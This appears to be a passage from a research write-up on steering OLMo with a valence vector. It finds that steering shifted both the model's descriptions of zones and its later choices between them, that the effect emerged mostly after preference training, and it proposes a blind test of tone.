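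Steering the model while it wrote the descriptions changed their emotional vocabulary, and those words shifted its choice even when it reread them without steering. Keeping the cache from the steered writing increased the shift. Steering could also outweigh the vocabulary, since the model could choose against a zone with a pleasant description if it reread that description under unpleasant steering.

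This is good evidence that steering affects more than word choice. A direct push on the output weights can't explain the result, because steering was off when the model answered and nothing about the valence vector favours "W6" over "H0". A weaker lexical explanation remains possible. The vector comes from pleasant and unpleasant passages, so adding it may leave the cache much as if the model had read pleasant words about that zone. In line with this explanation, steering passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much. The model seems to have treated the valence as information about the place.

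A valence direction can also exist without having this effect. The researchers built the vector separately for four stages of OLMo's training, and the versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.995. Yet the vector had little effect on the base model, and most of the effect appeared after the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Measuring the activations alone would have given no reason to expect this difference in behaviour.

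The experiment doesn't show that hidden valence changes the tone of a model's prose, because the outcome was a choice between two names. It also doesn't separate valence from arousal. Three of the four pleasant states are calm, while distress and dread are agitated, so the vector probably runs from calm pleasure to tense displeasure. To address the first problem, the researchers could turn steering off after the model has read the fixed text, ask the model to write something new about each zone, and have readers rate the tone without knowing which zone was steered. If the writing about the pleasantly steered zone were more pleasant, steering couldn't have caused this by directly making pleasant words more likely, since it was off during the writing.
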